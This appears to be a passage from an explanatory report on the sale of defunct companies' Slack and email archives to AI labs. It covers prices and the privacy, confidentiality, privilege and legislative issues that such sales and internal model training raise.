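AI developers want these archives because they are building agents that carry out office tasks, and finished documents on the web don't show how people did the work. *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news agency 财联社, gives an example. An employee can't log in to a website and opens a support ticket. Engineers discuss the cause on Slack, one of them changes some code, and an email explains the solution. Together, the four records show an agent how to solve the problem from start to finish.

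Developers use such records to build simulated offices, where a program rewards the agent for good results. Nick Heiner, who leads this work at the data company Surge AI, wants archives with varied situations, disagreements and judgement calls, which are also the conversations employees are least likely to want strangers to read.

The buyers include AI labs and companies that build simulated offices for them, and prices vary widely. SpaceX has discussed buying records from defunct start-ups to train its Grok models, according to *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models* (Constantin, 2026).

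| Seller | Material | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Spirit Airlines | Most of its corporate data | $10 million |
| Warmly, an AI start-up | Slack, code, files and meeting transcripts | Up to $300,000 offered, refused |
| Typical failed start-up | Slack, email, code and other files | $10,000 to $100,000 |
| Keelan Miskell's crypto start-up | Code | About $25,000 |
| Keelan Miskell's crypto start-up | Slack, Google, Notion and Figma data | Probably about $15,000, still pending |

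The typical range comes from heise online's *Lucrative internal data*, which relays a Forbes report. The figures for Miskell come from *MIT Technology Review*, as summarised in *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026). Even if the entire sale price is attributed to the emails and Teams records, Spirit received less than two cents for each one.

SimpleClosure, a company that helps start-ups shut down, has handled more than 150 sales through a service it launched in April 2026, and 47 per cent of its deals now include code or data. Protege, which helps companies judge whether their internal data is fit to sell, handled at least $100 million in sales between January and mid-August, up from about $30 million in the same period of 2025.

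Companies sell their message archives to make money from data they would otherwise delete. Miskell was glad that two and a half years of work were "worth something to someone somewhere". A bankrupt company also has a duty to raise what it can for its creditors. But the proceeds usually go to senior creditors and investors, not to the employees who wrote the messages. Spirit's flight attendants were still owed holiday and sick pay when the airline sold its data, according to their union.

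It is also unclear how much the data helps. No company has published tests that compare training on real workplace records with the alternatives. Futurism's *Whale Fall* asks whether the habits of failed companies are the best preparation for an agent meant to succeed in business. Those habits probably don't matter for fixing a login problem, but they could matter more for an agent that learns to set prices or choose investments.

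Most sales are private, so no judge approves them and there is no public record of the terms. Warmly's founder could refuse Mercor's offer, but employees at a start-up that accepts a similar offer may never hear about it.

### Whether a trained model contains personal data

The European Union's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), covers information about identifiable people. If a model contains such information, whoever holds the model needs a legal basis for keeping the information. People may be able to demand its deletion, though whether it can be deleted from a model is partly a technical question. The GDPR doesn't apply to an anonymous model itself, although it did apply to the messages during training.

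Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a 2024 discussion paper that language models do not store personal data, because they hold statistical relationships between fragments of text. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, took a stricter view that December. Its Opinion 28/2024 said that regulators must judge each model separately. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if both of these risks are insignificant:

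- Someone could extract personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model.
- Someone could obtain such data by querying the model, whether or not they meant to.

Regulators have to consider every method that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain personal data from the model. They can look at how the developer chose and cleaned the data, whether it used techniques such as differential privacy, and how the model did in tests for extraction and membership inference. The developer also needs records to prove that it took these steps and got these test results.

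Under this test, many of the fine-tuned models in the Enron experiments would be hard to describe as anonymous. The LLaDA model that restored 29 per cent of missing phone numbers is a clear example. VaultGemma, which reproduced none of the training passages that researchers tested, is much more likely to pass.

The opinion allows regulators to judge an employee-only model differently from a public one, because fewer people can attack it. That is sensible up to a point, but colleagues are often better placed than outsiders to extract a secret, and the test for anonymity also counts information that users obtain by accident. An internal model therefore isn't necessarily anonymous just because outsiders can't reach it.

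The Board adopted new guidelines on anonymisation in July 2026. PPC Land reports that their test is whether someone could isolate a person's record, link it to other information or infer something specific about that person. Membership inference can be enough to fail the last part. This is a problem for scrubbed models, because membership inference still worked well on the court judgments that Lukas and colleagues had scrubbed.

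In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's highest court held that data with names replaced by codes can be personal for the company that collected it but not necessarily for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. The GDPR might therefore not apply to a European buyer who cannot reasonably identify anyone in an archive. The seller would still have to inform people of who receives their data, because the court judged that duty from the position of the company that collected it.

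The GDPR and the court's ruling are binding. The Board's opinion and guidelines are very influential with regulators, but a court could disagree with them. None of these rules would protect the Fenbrook closing date, because it isn't information about a person.

### An employer's right to reuse staff messages

An employer in the EU can't reuse messages just because they are on its servers. It needs one of the legal bases listed in the GDPR. Consent rarely works, because European regulators doubt that employees can refuse their employer freely. The more likely basis is *legitimate interests*, which has three requirements:

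- The employer has a lawful and specific interest, such as a better writing assistant.
- It needs the messages to achieve this, and no less intrusive method would work.
- Its interest outweighs the effect on the people concerned, taking account of what they could reasonably expect.

The Fenbrook firm could meet the first requirement easily. The second is harder, because the firm could train on announcements that all staff may read and use retrieval for the rest. The third depends partly on what the firm told people. Employees who know that the firm may search their mail in an investigation wouldn't necessarily expect it to train a model on their complaints about a manager, and clients and suppliers who wrote to the firm would expect it even less.

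The GDPR restricts the use of information about health, religion, trade union membership and several other subjects, and legitimate interests alone don't justify using it. The note about the site manager's sick leave falls under this rule, so the firm would have to keep such details out of the training text or find a specific exception that covers them. EU countries can also add their own rules for employment, and in some of them the employer may need to involve a works council, which represents staff.

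Selling an archive of workplace messages is harder to justify than using it to train an internal assistant, because an outside buyer gets the messages and uses them for its own purposes. Constantin notes that in Europe, bankruptcy doesn't give a company the right to sell data it had no right to sell before.

US law gives employers much more freedom. The law professor Ifeoma Ajunwa told *MIT Technology Review* that no federal law bans these sales, though she believes employers should get workers' express consent first. The lawyer Greg Ewing called the data "legally radioactive", a warning about possible lawsuits.

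California is a partial exception. Its Consumer Privacy Act has fully covered employees of larger businesses since 2023, because it defines a consumer as any resident of the state. But the law doesn't treat properly de-identified data as personal information. That helps explain why Spirit's agreement used California's de-identification standard, and why how well the data was de-identified mattered so much to the union.

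Contracts can give workers more protection than the general law does. Spirit's revised terms exclude material that a collective agreement already made confidential. Most American workers have no union, so they have no such agreement.

### Clients' confidences and trade secrets

Companies hold other people's secrets as well as their own. A client may have shared its plans under a confidentiality agreement that lets the company use them for only one project. Training a model on those plans could break the agreement even if the model never repeats them, and selling them would be a more obvious breach. Removing names doesn't help much, because these agreements usually cover the information itself.

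Trade secret law adds some protection. In both the US and the EU, information qualifies only if it is secret, it has value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Access lists are good evidence of such steps. A firm that trains a shared model on restricted files weakens its case, since a competitor could argue that the firm had stopped controlling who could learn what was in them.

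The Spirit agreement shows how hard it could be for a third party to recover its losses. PPC Land reports that Spirit made few promises beyond owning the data and having authority to sell it, and that these promises expired when the sale closed. Google accepted the files with all faults. A supplier whose secret prices were in the archive would first have to learn that they were there. It could then try to sue Google, but the airline would have no continuing business to sue.

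Lawyers have stricter duties. The American Bar Association, the main US lawyers' organisation, advised them in Formal Opinion 512 (2024) to get a client's informed consent before entering the client's information into an AI tool that learns from it. The opinion says a general clause in the engagement letter isn't enough. It also warns that such a tool could improperly disclose a client's information even if only lawyers at the same firm use it, which is an example of the access boundary problem. The association's opinions interpret professional rules that most US states have adopted in some form, but the opinions themselves aren't law.

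### Lawyer-client privilege

*Privilege* lets a client withhold communications with its lawyer from an opponent in court. It is separate from the lawyer's duty of confidentiality, and the client can lose it by showing the advice to outsiders.

A company's attorney-client privilege belongs to the company, not to the employees who wrote the emails. The US Supreme Court ruled in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Weintraub* (1985) that a trustee who takes over a bankrupt company can give up its privilege. Former directors may therefore be unable to prevent the release of legal advice they relied on.

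Spirit's August list included legal memos and litigation files, which don't appear in the published summaries of the November exclusions. If lawyers' advice reaches a buyer in readable form, an opponent in a lawsuit could argue that the seller waived attorney-client privilege. De-identification wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because "PERSON advises that staff consultation must start by April" is still legal advice. Losing the privilege could matter even when a failed company has little left to defend, since its former directors can face lawsuits for years.

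The law is less settled when a firm trains a model for internal use. The Fenbrook firm's assistant might repeat the lawyer's advice on consultation to a technician, who then passes it to a union. When deciding whether an accidental disclosure like this waives privilege, US courts often ask whether the client took reasonable precautions. A firm that trained a shared model on its lawyer's unfiltered mail would struggle to show that it did. Excluding every message to or from a lawyer would avoid most of the problem, though copies pasted into other threads would remain.

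### Washington's proposed Worker Data Privacy Act

Washington State's proposed Worker Data Privacy Act would restrict employers from selling or transferring workers' data for AI training, according to *Politicians Scrambling to Ban Companies From Training AI on Your Work Emails* (Wilkins, 2026), which relays a *Seattle Times* report. The act would also aim to stop employers from reusing emails and Slack messages to train their own models. State representative Mary Fosse, the sponsor, says current law lets employers treat workers' messages "like scrap metal they can sell to AI labs".

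The bill was still a proposal on 2 December 2026, and the legislature's next regular session starts in January 2027. Washington has a poor record of passing such privacy laws. It had no general privacy law in August 2026, even though other states had copied its model, according to GeekWire's *Washington state pioneered a privacy model for the nation*.

Most importantly, the proposal would ban sales of de-identified workplace records too. Under this rule, a sale like Spirit's would be illegal however well the contractor de-identified the records. As a side effect, the ban would protect some business secrets, because the messages that contain them couldn't be sold. Creditors would lose a source of money, and AI developers would have to find records elsewhere or pay people to create them.

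The effect on internal assistants would depend on the final wording. A broad ban on training could stop a firm from fine-tuning a model even on announcements that every employee may read, which pose little confidentiality risk. A ban only on selling archives would still let the Fenbrook technician learn the closing date in the same way.
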